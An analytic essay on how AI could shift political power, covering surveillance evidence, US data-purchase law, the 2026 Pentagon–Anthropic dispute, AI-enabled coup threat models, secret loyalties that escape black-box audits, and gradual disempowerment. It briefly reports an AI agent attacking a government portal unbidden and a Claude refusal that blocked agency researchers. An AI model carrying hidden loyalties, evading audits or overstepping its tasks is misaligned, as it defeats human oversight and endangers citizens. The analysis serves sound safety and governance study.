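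Even with those errors, the model can be used to intimidate people. Suppose 100 of the million people are organizers, and the model flags 90% of them and 0.1% of everyone else. The list has about 1,090 names, and only 90 of them (8%) belong to organizers. No honest court would convict on that basis, but the list works well as a threat because someone who keeps quiet has a 99.9% chance of staying off it, while an organizer has a 10% chance. Errors would weaken the threat only if they were so common that keeping quiet no longer protected anyone.

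### Evidence from China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studied whether unrest leads Chinese local governments to buy facial-recognition AI and whether the purchases then reduce unrest. The study combined 9,267 episodes of unrest from a database of news reports with nearly 3 million government contracts, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT Study Reveals How AI Helps China’s Authoritarian Regime Stay in Control*.

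Governments bought more facial recognition technology after local unrest. It was harder to test whether the technology then reduced unrest, because places that buy a lot of surveillance equipment differ from places that don't. The researchers used the weather, since some conditions make people more likely to gather outdoors. The same weather led to less unrest in areas that had already bought more facial recognition than in areas that had bought less.

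This is good evidence that the purchases helped reduce unrest, but it doesn't isolate the software's effect. Governments also bought high-resolution cameras after unrest, and they may have made other changes to their policing. The study also relies on news reports to count unrest, so it would overstate the effect if tighter control kept protests out of the news.

Xu Xu argues in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021) that a ruler who can't tell who his enemies are has to keep the whole population reasonably content, for example by spending on public services. In Xu's account, once surveillance lets him identify his most determined opponents, repressing them is cheaper.

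Chinese counties got digital surveillance systems at different times, so Xu compared changes in counties that had just received one with changes over the same period in counties that hadn't. Surveillance was followed by more spending on public security, more arrests of political activists and less provision of public goods. The comparison removes permanent differences between counties, but it would mislead if officials installed the systems first where they expected trouble, because arrests might have risen there anyway. The systems also predate language models, so people had to do much more of the reading.

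### How far this applies to democracies

The findings about deterrence probably apply to democracies better than those about arrests. A democratic government can't normally jail someone for organizing a peaceful protest, and a newspaper or an opposition mayor can challenge one that tries. But people may change their behavior just because they think someone is watching. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects dropped suddenly after Snowden's disclosures in June 2013. This is only weak evidence about political behavior, because reading an encyclopedia is very different from organizing an opposition.

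Poland is a more direct case. In 2019 Senator Krzysztof Brejza ran the main opposition group's parliamentary campaign. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, later found that someone had hacked his phone 33 times that year with Pegasus, spyware that its maker says it sells only to governments. State television broadcast doctored versions of messages stolen from his phone. The ruling party won parliament's more powerful lower house that year but lost power in 2023, and the new parliament set up an inquiry into the spyware.

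An incumbent can watch one campaign manager without AI by assigning a few officers to do it. AI adds more when the opposition is large and has no obvious leaders. It would let an incumbent search through donors, volunteers and petition signers for people with a government job or an unpaid tax bill. He could put pressure on them without arresting anyone, so the courts might never hear about it.

The Chinese results are therefore best treated as evidence that the chain can work when nothing stops the last step. In a democracy, the outcome depends on whether courts, journalists and voters can still stop that step, and on what data the law lets officials collect.

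### What American agencies can buy

American law protects some data well when the government demands it. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of a person's location records from a phone company. A federal statute also restricts what phone and email companies may hand to the government voluntarily.

Much of that protection disappears when the government buys the data. A weather app can collect a phone's location and sell it to a data broker, a company that trades in personal information, and the broker can sell it to a government agency. In 2021 the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for data it bought. It had given its staff permission to search Americans' phone locations five times in two and a half years.

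Five searches is very few, but at that time a person had to look through the results. The data usually come without names, but a phone that spends every night at one house and every weekday at one school isn't hard to identify. A model that can identify everyone who attended a rally this way gives an agency a reason to search far more often. In a report declassified in 2023, advisers to the director of national intelligence warned that purchased data now covered nearly everyone, in detail that agencies could once get only by targeting particular people, if at all.

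Other safeguards also have gaps:

- **The Privacy Act of 1974** forbids agencies to keep records of how people exercise their free-speech rights, but makes an exception for authorized law enforcement.
- **Lawsuits** require a plaintiff who can show harm. People rarely learn that an agency has bought their data, and in 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to foreign-intelligence wiretaps because the plaintiffs couldn't show that anyone had listened to them.
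- **Agencies' own rules** on purchased data can be fairly strict, but the executive can rewrite them.
- **State laws** don't bind federal agencies. Montana restricted purchases by its own government in 2025.

The main gap in US law is that agencies can buy data that they would otherwise need a court order to get. The House passed a bill to stop this, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, in April 2024, but the Senate never voted on it. The EU's AI Act restricts live facial recognition by police in public places, but it doesn't apply to systems used only for national security.

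### The Pentagon and Anthropic

This gap in the law was part of a 2026 dispute between the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the department told Anthropic in fall 2025 to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

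Anthropic argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. The company also considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people.

The Pentagon objected to a supplier having any say over lawful operations. According to WFMD, its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal. Emil Michael, the official who led the negotiations, said in a court declaration that Anthropic had wanted the department to call the company in real time whenever it needed an exception.

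The term "mass surveillance" has no settled legal meaning, so Anthropic's exclusion could restrict the Pentagon more than existing law does. An agency that buys location data on a million Americans and has a model search it may be acting lawfully, though many people would call that mass surveillance. Anthropic's exclusion might prohibit this even though "all lawful uses" would allow it.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or possibly invoke a law that could compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. In early March the government formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes.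 AFP's *Anthropic takes Trump administration to court over Pentagon row* (2026) reports that no American company had publicly received such a label before.

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March and called the government's reasoning "Orwellian", according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* (2026). On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for public criticism, and noted that Michael had emailed the company on 4 March, after the formal designation, to say a deal was "very close".

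On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on the second designation, upholding the ban by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth had raised the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down during operations, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. The evidence included Claude's refusal to answer some researchers' questions at one agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Lin's order describes what appears to be the same incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic fixed the problem.

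The two rulings can both stand because the statutes differ, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains.

| | San Francisco, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Whose sabotage or interference counts as a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Must the supplier mean harm? | Yes | No, though the dissenting judge thought so |
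| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Struck down the designation and the wider bans | Upheld the exclusion from Pentagon contracts |

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the request was still pending, and Morse thought the court would probably grant it (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

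### Leaving the limits to a company

Critics of the Pentagon and critics of Anthropic both dislike the idea of a company deciding how far the government may go. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, speaks for the America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but he argues that it can't expect to become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues have a similar concern about AI procurement in general, which they think moves decisions about values from elected officials to developers.

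The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil-liberties group, supported Anthropic in court but doesn't want people's privacy to depend on the company. In *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026), EFF objects to deciding Americans' exposure to surveillance in closed contract talks and blames Congress for leaving the matter to "the whims of private companies". EFF wants a statute, whereas Thayer wants officials answerable to the president to decide. This difference matters a great deal if the limit is meant to restrain the president.

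Anthropic's exclusion was a weaker safeguard than the argument over it suggests, because it was only a contract term. The company couldn't see the department's prompts, so it would have had to learn of a violation some other way, and it couldn't switch off a model that was already in use. The Pentagon could also turn to another supplier, and OpenAI made a deal within hours of Anthropic's refusal. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said the company would change the contract to rule out domestic surveillance of Americans. Caitlin Kalinowski, a manager at OpenAI, resigned over the deal because she thought the company had rushed it.

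Thayer's objection was strongest in early 2026, when Claude was the only model of its kind on the Pentagon's classified systems and a refusal could have disrupted operations. Each additional supplier makes the "veto" less of a problem for the military, but also makes one company's refusal less useful to the public, because the Pentagon can give the work to another company.

Refusing has also become riskier. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the September ruling may let the government use the supply-chain law against American companies whose restrictions conflict with its operational requirements. A supplier smaller than Anthropic might not be able to afford two lawsuits to contest a designation.

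A statute like the 2024 bill would bind every supplier and agency and make it much safer to sign contracts that allow "all lawful uses."

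## Seizing power with few human supporters

Surveillance can identify a leader's opponents, but he still needs police to arrest them. To defy a court or cancel an election, he also needs an army that will help him or at least stay in its barracks. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let one person or a very small group take over a country without the help of most of these people.

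### Why a coup needs people

In a military coup, officers use or threaten force to replace the government. In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh draws on 300 hours of interviews with participants and data on 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000 to explain why about half of all coups fail. He treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person's best move depends on what the others do. Few officers want to fight their own army, and none wants to be on the losing side, so each tries to guess whom the others will support.

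As an invented example, suppose an officer dislikes the plotters, so helping them costs him 2, while ending up on the losing side costs him 10. If he thinks the coup will succeed with probability p, his expected costs are:

Staying loyal: 10 × p

Joining the coup: 10 × (1 − p) + 2

An officer joins the coup if he thinks its chance of success is above 60%. If every officer puts the chance at 70%, they all join and the coup succeeds, even though none of them wanted it. If they all put it at 50%, they stay loyal and the coup fails.

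Coup plotters try to look as if they have already won, which Singh calls "making a fact", according to a review in Australian Outlook. They seize radio stations and announce that the old government has fallen. In the 2025 AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson describes another tactic from Singh's book, in which the plotters call the senior commanders to a meeting and announce that everyone there supports the coup. If nobody objects, each commander concludes that the others agree.

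A small force can seize power if everyone else stands aside. Sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967. But The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* notes that plotters in Ghana the same year failed despite controlling the messaging, because mid-level officers loyal to the government arrested them. Coups are very rare in established democracies because soldiers mostly support the constitution and expect other soldiers to do the same.

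A military robot would obey whoever it was designed to obey, regardless of which side seemed likely to win. With enough robots, a plotter could worry less about winning over officers on the day of a coup, but he would need to influence earlier decisions about which software the army installs and whose orders that software follows.

### The argument in five premises

The case made by Davidson and colleagues comes down to five premises:

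1. Anyone who holds power today needs many other people to cooperate, and those people can refuse.
2. AI will surpass the best human experts at what a coup requires, such as strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design, and will control robots that can do a soldier's work.
3. Competition will push armies, governments and AI companies to replace people with these systems.
4. A few people will be able to decide whom the systems obey, or will keep the most powerful ones to themselves.
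5. At least one of those people will try to seize power, and nobody will stop them in time.

They do not estimate how many people would try to seize power. They think the most likely plotter is someone who at first wants only a little more power. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) also argues that AI could let a coup succeed with few conspirators. It adds a case without a plot, in which a government comes to depend on a company's AI for critical operations and gradually loses control to it.

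### Three ways to need fewer people

The fourth premise covers three separate risk factors.

| Risk factor | Who could use it | What AI would have to do | What could block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty to one leader | Heads of state, military commanders, heads of AI companies | Replace soldiers, officials or engineers | Courts, legislatures and buyers who reject such systems |
| Secret loyalty | Mainly heads of AI companies; also other insiders and foreign states | Do most AI research, so that few people see how it is done | Audits, training records, staff who report wrongdoing |
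| Exclusive access | Company executives, senior officials | Far outperform everyone else's AI | Competitors, rules on disclosure and sharing |

Open loyalty requires no deception, since a president can say that military software should obey the commander in chief. Davidson said on AXRP that he couldn't be confident American law forbids this, because the Constitution's drafters didn't have a robot army in mind, although he thinks it would violate the document's intent. The same thing could happen through carelessness. In one scenario from Davidson and colleagues, the military rushes to deploy a system trained to follow both the law and the head of state, without clear guidance on which comes first when they conflict.

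A secret loyalty is an AI system's hidden, built-in disposition to serve the interests of one person or group. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* explains that some secret loyalties would appear only in narrow circumstances and lead to one fixed action, while others would operate all the time and let the system choose what to do. Davidson and colleagues have the second kind in mind.

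*AI Integrity* (2026) lists foreign states and insiders among those who might plant a secret loyalty in an AI system, but notes that an ordinary insider has only his own access and expertise. The head of a company who had replaced most of his engineers with obedient AI would not be limited in this way. His systems could pass the loyalty on to the next generation they helped design, and eventually to systems used by governments and armies.

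Exclusive access matters most if AI progress speeds up sharply. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI fully takes over AI research, better software alone will produce as much progress as three years at recent rates. A four-month lead would then be about as large as the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. His estimate comes from work he had not yet published.

Even a large lead in AI doesn't put anyone in charge of a country. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) reasonably argues that anyone who predicts a permanent loss of power has to explain why the usual ways of correcting an abuse would fail.

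### From better AI to control of a country

Davidson and colleagues describe four ways to seize power with military AI. A leader could command it openly, someone could make it secretly loyal to them, an attacker could hack it, or a group with exclusive access to advanced AI could secretly build its own force. The first three work only after the armed forces have deployed a lot of military AI. The fourth doesn't depend on that, but it is the most speculative because it requires AI that can design weapons, and robots that can manufacture them with almost no human workers.

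The route closest to present-day politics begins with an elected leader who weakens checks on his power step by step, as Erdoğan did in Turkey. AI could help him in several ways, which might fit together like this:

1. His government uses cheap AI labor to exercise legal powers it never had the staff to use fully, and directs them at his opponents.
2. He replaces officials with AI systems that follow his instructions, even in bodies that are there to check him, such as electoral commissions.
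3. He uses better AI than his opponents have to find gaps in the constitution and plan his next moves.
4. A war or other emergency gives him a reason to deploy military AI quickly, under his own command.
5. A court or the legislature orders him to stop. He ignores it and sends machines to clear the protesters from the streets.

The fifth step is an executive coup. The first four steps might each have majority support and some legal basis, so opponents would struggle to agree on when to resist, as they do in ordinary backsliding. AI most changes how backsliding ends. Corrales and Stokes found that aspiring autocrats most often lose power by losing an election, but a leader with an obedient automated army could ignore the result. In the formal model, this means that φ, his chance of staying in office without voters' support, is close to 1.

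In another of their scenarios, which doesn't involve robots, most of an army's officers rely on the same AI adviser. Plotters hack it and use it to tell everyone at once that the military already backs the coup, much as plotters in Singh's account use a captured radio station.

### What is already true in 2026

The first premise is still true, because people do the work governments depend on. In April 2025, Davidson and colleagues wrote that AI would have to become much more capable before the other premises could hold.

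Armed forces have since adopted AI quickly, but mainly to assist people. Two American systems, for example, do not replace the soldiers who would have to surround a parliament. In December 2025 the Pentagon announced GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial AI models to more than 3 million military personnel, civilian employees and contractors, according to Savage Minds' *Perilous Surrender*. SOFREP's *Pentagon Bets $15B on Artificial Intelligence to Outthink Adversaries* (2026) reports that the Maven targeting system processed 1,000 targets under human oversight in the first 24 hours of American strikes on Iran.

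Some governments say they will hand much of their work to AI, though so far these are only announcements. According to *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, an October 2026 essay, the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years. Russia's digital development minister has said that AI could replace half of the country's officials.

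AI already has some of the abilities this threat model assumes. It has out-persuaded elite debaters in text conversations, and in spring 2026 Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos model from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. There is much less evidence that AI can plan a seizure of power. Davidson told the AXRP podcast that he expected strategic planning to develop later than coding and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically during training.

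Researchers have already built simple secret loyalties into freely available models, according to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026). The paper also mentions a widely deployed model that consistently looked up one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This is worrying, but it doesn't show that anyone intended the behavior. That AI systems will pass loyalties on to their successors is still only a forecast.

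Access to the most powerful AI is already unequal. Anthropic gave Mythos to selected companies so they could fix their own systems before attackers had anything similar. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* reports that in June 2026 the US government temporarily forbade Anthropic to give foreigners access to its two most powerful models, and that the company cut off all users until 30 June. A few executives and officials made these decisions, but no company has a monopoly. GenAI.mil, for example, offers models from Google and OpenAI as well as Grok.

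### Objections and replies

Armed forces may take decades to automate, and people inside institutions often resist. China's Zero Trust system flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism, but local governments began to roll it back in 2019 under pressure from the officials it monitored. Davidson and colleagues reply that competition, especially between the United States and China, will speed up military automation, and that a coup wouldn't need a fully automated army. Davidson told AXRP that controlling 10% of the forces might be enough if the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis.

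That reply is weaker than it seems. If the other 90% are human soldiers, the plotter still has to convince them that he has won, and some may fight back, as officers did in Ghana in 1967. The coups that needed only a few dozen soldiers also took place in countries with far weaker institutions than established democracies. Davidson himself notes that a company would have difficulty seizing power through secret loyalties, because a modern military would probably use hundreds of specialized AI systems and its security staff already look for foreign tampering.

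A plotter's rivals may also have powerful AI. Davidson and colleagues expect rising costs and government centralization to reduce the number of leading developers, but they acknowledge evidence against this. In the dataset they cite, the most expensive models to train came from four groups between 2000 and 2020 and from more than twenty since. Less wealthy developers can also often match the leaders' abilities within a year or two.

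Having equally good AI helps a leader's opponents less if the army's machines openly obey him. They can ask a chatbot for legal advice, but they can't install their own software on the army's robots. The objection about rivals is therefore strong when the threat comes from a company with a narrow lead in AI, but weak when it comes from a president who controls the military hardware.

Physical control also takes people. Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that "seeing is not enforcing", because autocrats still depend on henchmen who can shirk or disobey. Even after a successful coup, the new rulers need the rest of society to cooperate. Davidson said on the AXRP podcast that one military government in Ghana handed power back because of widespread discontent.

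Davidson and colleagues answer that robots could eventually replace both the henchmen and any workers who go on strike. They cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1. But robots can't yet do the work at any price, so Lian's objection holds for now.

The essay on automated henchmen argues that a ruler who replaces his officials with AI comes to depend on the few engineers who maintain it, or on a foreign supplier that can cut him off. The engineers could delay or distort the information he receives. Russia exempted technology workers from conscription in 2022, which suggests that its government knows how much it needs them. A small group of engineers might stop a coup, but they might also join it or sell their help to a rival plotter, so they are a poor substitute for a large civil service as a check on power.

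Finally, a plotter has to trust the AI. If a company can give a model a secret loyalty, the company's head should worry that the model has secret goals of its own. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson, suggested that someone with a comfortable life might not accept even a 5% chance of this. The behavior of AI agents in 2026 gave plotters more reason to hesitate. *When AI Takes Control of Weapons Systems*, a Common Dreams opinion piece, mentions an OpenAI agent that attacked an Australian government portal without being instructed to.

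Davidson replied that a company willing to deploy a model has already accepted some risk, and that making the model loyal to the company's boss might add little more. He agreed that a plotter would need to spread his AI more widely and quickly than he otherwise would, so fear of losing control of it might hold him back. But a plotter who mistakenly trusts his AI can still carry out a coup, and the AI might later take power from him.

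Davidson put the probability of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, but called the figure "very made up". He reached it by imagining two uncertain steps, each with a probability of about 40%, which multiply to 16%. If each probability were 20%, the result would be 4%. The figure shows how seriously he takes the risk, but it shouldn't carry much weight as a forecast.

### Rules, audits and several suppliers

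Davidson and colleagues want safeguards in place before AI can help much with a coup. They propose that government AI follow the law and not serve a party's interests. They also propose that orders to military AI go through several officers, so that no one person controls enough of it to stage a coup.

The rule requiring several officers' approval is probably the more valuable one. If the law lets robots obey the president without question, a law-following robot might help him seize power, but requiring three officers' approval would still give two other people the chance to refuse. Filan raised another drawback of strict obedience to the law with Davidson, noting that American independence was itself illegal. If California tried to secede, people would decide at the time what a human army should do, but the designers of an automated army would have partly decided this years earlier, perhaps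 without noticing.

Audits are the main safeguard against secret loyalties. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that a loyalty confined to narrow circumstances can escape audits that test a model only from outside. Davidson and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues in which a team limited to outside testing missed a model's hidden objective, while teams that could examine its training data found it. Auditors therefore need access to training data, which a company may refuse to give, citing security or trade secrets. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* recommends preventing secret loyalties by making sure that nobody can secretly change a model, its training data or the computers that train it. These controls have to apply to the chief executive too, because he is one of the people most able to get around them.

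Governments could also buy from several suppliers. Davidson suggested on AXRP that one company's AI might control a military robot while another company's AI could shut it down. If each system has a 5% chance of a secret loyalty and the two are independent, the chance that both are compromised is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, and even then they might not serve the same person. But the systems aren't independent if both companies used the same AI to design them. Having two suppliers also offers little protection against open loyalty, since a president can order both to build systems that obey him. And a robot that a second company can shut down might fail in a war. The court that upheld Anthropic's exclusion from Pentagon contracts had a similar concern.

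Sharing access makes it harder for anyone to have AI that nobody else can match, but also gives more people the chance to misuse it. Davidson and colleagues would therefore set different access rules for each ability. AI that gives strategic advice should be widely available, hacking tools should go first to the people who protect critical systems, and several government bodies should oversee AI that designs weapons without sharing it widely. They also advise against merging AI development into one national project unless other dangers make that necessary. Davidson later told AXRP that a carefully designed national project might be safer than the current situation, in which little constrains the companies.

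A leader determined to seize power could remove many of these safeguards. Davidson and colleagues reply that some leaders would try to seize power only if an easy opportunity arose, and that a government can't change a supplier's terms by itself. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic has weakened the argument about suppliers, because the government couldn't rewrite Anthropic's terms but could ban the company's products and turn to OpenAI instead.

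The commitment AI companies signed at the White House in 2026 is voluntary and creates no supervisory body, according to Common Dreams. A statute would be harder for a leader to escape, but the legislature would have to pass one while it could still defy him.

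## Governments that need their citizens less

A ruler can benefit from needing fewer people without planning a coup. Most governments depend on taxes from their citizens' work, employ citizens as officials and soldiers, and count on most people to obey the law without force. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this dependence may have done more than elections to keep governments responsive, and that AI could reduce it without anyone seizing power.

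### How dependence gives citizens leverage

The argument has four steps:

1. A government needs things that only its citizens can supply.
2. Citizens can withhold them, so ignoring citizens is expensive.
3. AI starts to supply some of those things, so it costs the government less when citizens withhold them.
4. Legislatures, agencies and other institutions then have less reason to respond to citizens.

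| What a government needs | How it has given citizens leverage | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes | Subjects in early modern England and France demanded representation when kings raised taxes | Taxes on AI profits replace taxes on wages |
| Skilled labor | States paid for schools and extended political rights to get educated workers | AI does the skilled work |
| Soldiers and police | They can refuse orders or let a government fall | Loyal machines take over some of their work |
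| Consent | Most people pay taxes and follow rules voluntarily | Cheap monitoring makes it easier to force them |

Suppose a government needs 100 units of revenue a year and gets 80 by taxing wages and what people spend them on. If a fifth of the population goes on strike, the government loses about 16. The reform the strikers want would cost only 5, so the government gives in. Now suppose AI does most of the work, and the companies that own it pay 90 of the 100. The same strike would cost the government only 2, which is less than the reform, so it can ignore the strikers. The companies now have the leverage instead, because the government depends on their taxes.

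This example leaves out elections. In a working democracy the strikers could vote for a different government, so a government's dependence on its citizens matters most once elections have stopped working well. An incumbent who can stay in office after losing (a high φ in the formal model) still has to worry about strikes and disobedient soldiers, unless AI has made those harmless too.

The second step has some historical support. Kulveit and colleagues point to South Korea and Taiwan, where authoritarian governments invested in education and the rule of law, and democracy followed two generations later. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) cites research arguing that factory employment makes mass protest more likely and more costly to suppress. Democracies in the early 20th century adapted to mass protest partly through social security and formal collective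 bargaining. But so much else changed in these countries that it's hard to say how much governments' dependence on their citizens contributed. Oil is a better test because it gives some governments a large income that depends little on their citizens' work.

### What oil revenue did to democracy

Political scientists call a government that lives on such income a rentier state. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested the idea with data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He measured reliance on oil as fuel exports as a share of gross domestic product (GDP), and democracy on a scale from 0 to 10. He controlled for income, the Muslim share of the population, membership of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), and how democratic each country had been five years earlier.

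Countries that relied more on oil tended to become less democratic. According to the model, a country with fuel exports of about 45% of GDP, like Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait in 1995, loses 1.5 points because of its oil. Other minerals had a similar effect, but food and other farm exports did not. This fits the dependence argument, because farming employs many more people and brings the state less money.

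The predicted effect is much smaller in richer countries. Ross calculated what would happen if a country of 20 million people with no oil exports began exporting $10 billion of oil a year:

| Income per person before the discovery | Predicted change in the democracy score after five years |
|---|---|
| $800 | −0.93 |
| $1,720 | −0.54 |
| $8,000 | −0.16 |

He also tested possible explanations for oil's effect. If oil has this effect because untaxed citizens demand less from their government, then controlling for taxes should reduce it. Doing so reduced it by only 17%, and the link between taxes and democracy faded within two or three years. Controlling for government spending reduced oil's effect by 7%, and controlling for military budgets reduced it by 6%. These tests are crude, but they suggest that lower taxes explain only a small part of the effect.

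*Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) challenged the finding that oil holds back democracy. Oil exporters may differ from other countries in lasting ways that also make them less democratic, such as weak institutions that predate the oil. The paper therefore compared each country with itself over time, using data from as far back as 1800, and found no evidence that oil or minerals had held democracy back. Ross had reported in a footnote to his own study that oil's effect was no longer statistically significant once he allowed for permanent differences between countries.

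Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed Haber and Menaldo's data and concluded that both sides were partly right. Before the 1970s, a few foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in the developing world. Governments then nationalized the industry or renegotiated their contracts and took the profits. From 1940 to 1980, oil producers became democracies at almost the same rate as other countries. After 1980, other countries became democracies at more than twice the rate of oil producers, and the difference remained when Andersen and Ross compared each country with itself over time.

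Haber and Menaldo had also counted 45 of 53 resource-reliant countries as helped or unaffected by their resources, largely because most had become more democratic. Andersen and Ross replied that this count left out the comparison with countries without oil, which had made much more progress toward democracy over the same period.

Andersen and Ross had a historical reason for where they split the data, and their finding holds for any break between 1982 and 1990, which reduces the risk that a convenient choice of year produced a false result. Their finding still hasn't settled the question. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, found no robust long-run effect of oil income on three measures of democracy. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, suggest that the effect may exist only in particular periods or places, and note that oil arguably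 paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela.

### How far the comparison with oil goes

The oil evidence comes mainly from dictatorships that stayed dictatorships. It is much less useful for judging whether an established democracy would break down if its government stopped needing income from its citizens. Ross notes that large oil discoveries had no discernible antidemocratic effect in Norway, Britain or the United States. Those three cases are mild evidence against the dependence argument.

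Oil seems to have helped autocrats only after the profits reached their governments, so with AI it matters who collects the profits. If companies keep most of them, the government doesn't become a rentier state, although it may face some very powerful companies. The comparison with oil fits best if a government taxes AI heavily and lives on the proceeds. Taxing AI is also a common proposal for supporting people who lose their jobs.

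Oil states sell mostly to foreigners, whereas AI companies may depend on customers at home, so a government that let its citizens become poor could damage its own tax base. Consumer spending is around 70% of US GDP. Kulveit and colleagues expect this incentive to weaken as AI systems make more of the purchasing decisions and households have less to spend.

The comparison with oil probably understates the risk in one respect. A government with oil money still has to hire people to run its ministries and guard its palaces. AI could reduce its need for those people as well as for taxpayers.

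### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues apply the argument to the economy and culture as well as the state. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and indirectly, because the systems don't work without them. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of both kinds of influence as AI takes over people's roles. It can happen without any AI system rebelling or any person wanting power, because companies and governments that keep people in charge lose out to competitors that don't.

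The most original part of the theory explains why one system might fail to correct another. In a simplified version:

1. Companies replace workers with AI, and more income goes to the owners.
2. Some of that money pays for lobbying and advertising in favor of further automation.
3. Voters ask the state to tax the companies and support people who have lost their incomes.
4. The state agrees, and citizens come to depend on its payments.
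5. The state now has economic leverage over citizens, who have little over the state.

In the milder outcome, people are comfortable and elections continue, but politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them, and few citizens can follow the reasons. In the extreme outcome, people can't afford land or energy because AI uses them more profitably, and Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction. The milder outcome is much easier to connect to known political processes, and it would still seriously weaken vertical accountability.

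This structural threat is hard to test. Kulveit and colleagues say that people overlook indirect influence because nobody has ever seen a society without it. That may be true, but without such a society for comparison, nobody can measure how much indirect influence contributes compared with voting. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. A long pause would give voters and legislatures time to respond.

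The theory also holds only if people fail to use the formal powers they still have. While their votes still count, voters could elect a government that limits automation. Kulveit and colleagues reply that such a government would lose ground to competing countries, and that culture shaped by AI might weaken the demand for limits. Both replies are plausible, but neither shows that citizens' loss of power would be permanent.

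One proposal is to measure this change before it goes too far, using indicators such as AI's share of GDP, the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. Legislatures could require companies to report the last two.

### The narrow corridor

A state can also become too weak to protect anyone. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor", where the state and society are strong enough to restrain each other. Outside the corridor is either a despotic Leviathan, a state that overpowers society, or an absent Leviathan, which can't keep order or protect rights. Both the state and society keep trying to gain power, so staying in the corridor takes constant adjustment.

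Bullock and colleagues consider how this balance would change with artificial general intelligence, by which they mean AI that performs at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of mental tasks. In government hands, it could make monitoring so cheap that officials punish every small offense. Their example is Tesla's driving software, which learned from human drivers to roll slowly through stop signs at empty intersections. Police usually overlook this, but in 2022 the company had to recall the software. Enforcing every rule this strictly would reduce a government's need for voluntary compliance, which is one source of citizens' leverage in the dependence argument.

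The same technology could also weaken the state. People could use AI to build financial structures that tax officials can't untangle, or to organize an insurgency. Even lawful activity by billions of AI agents might be too much for regulators to follow.

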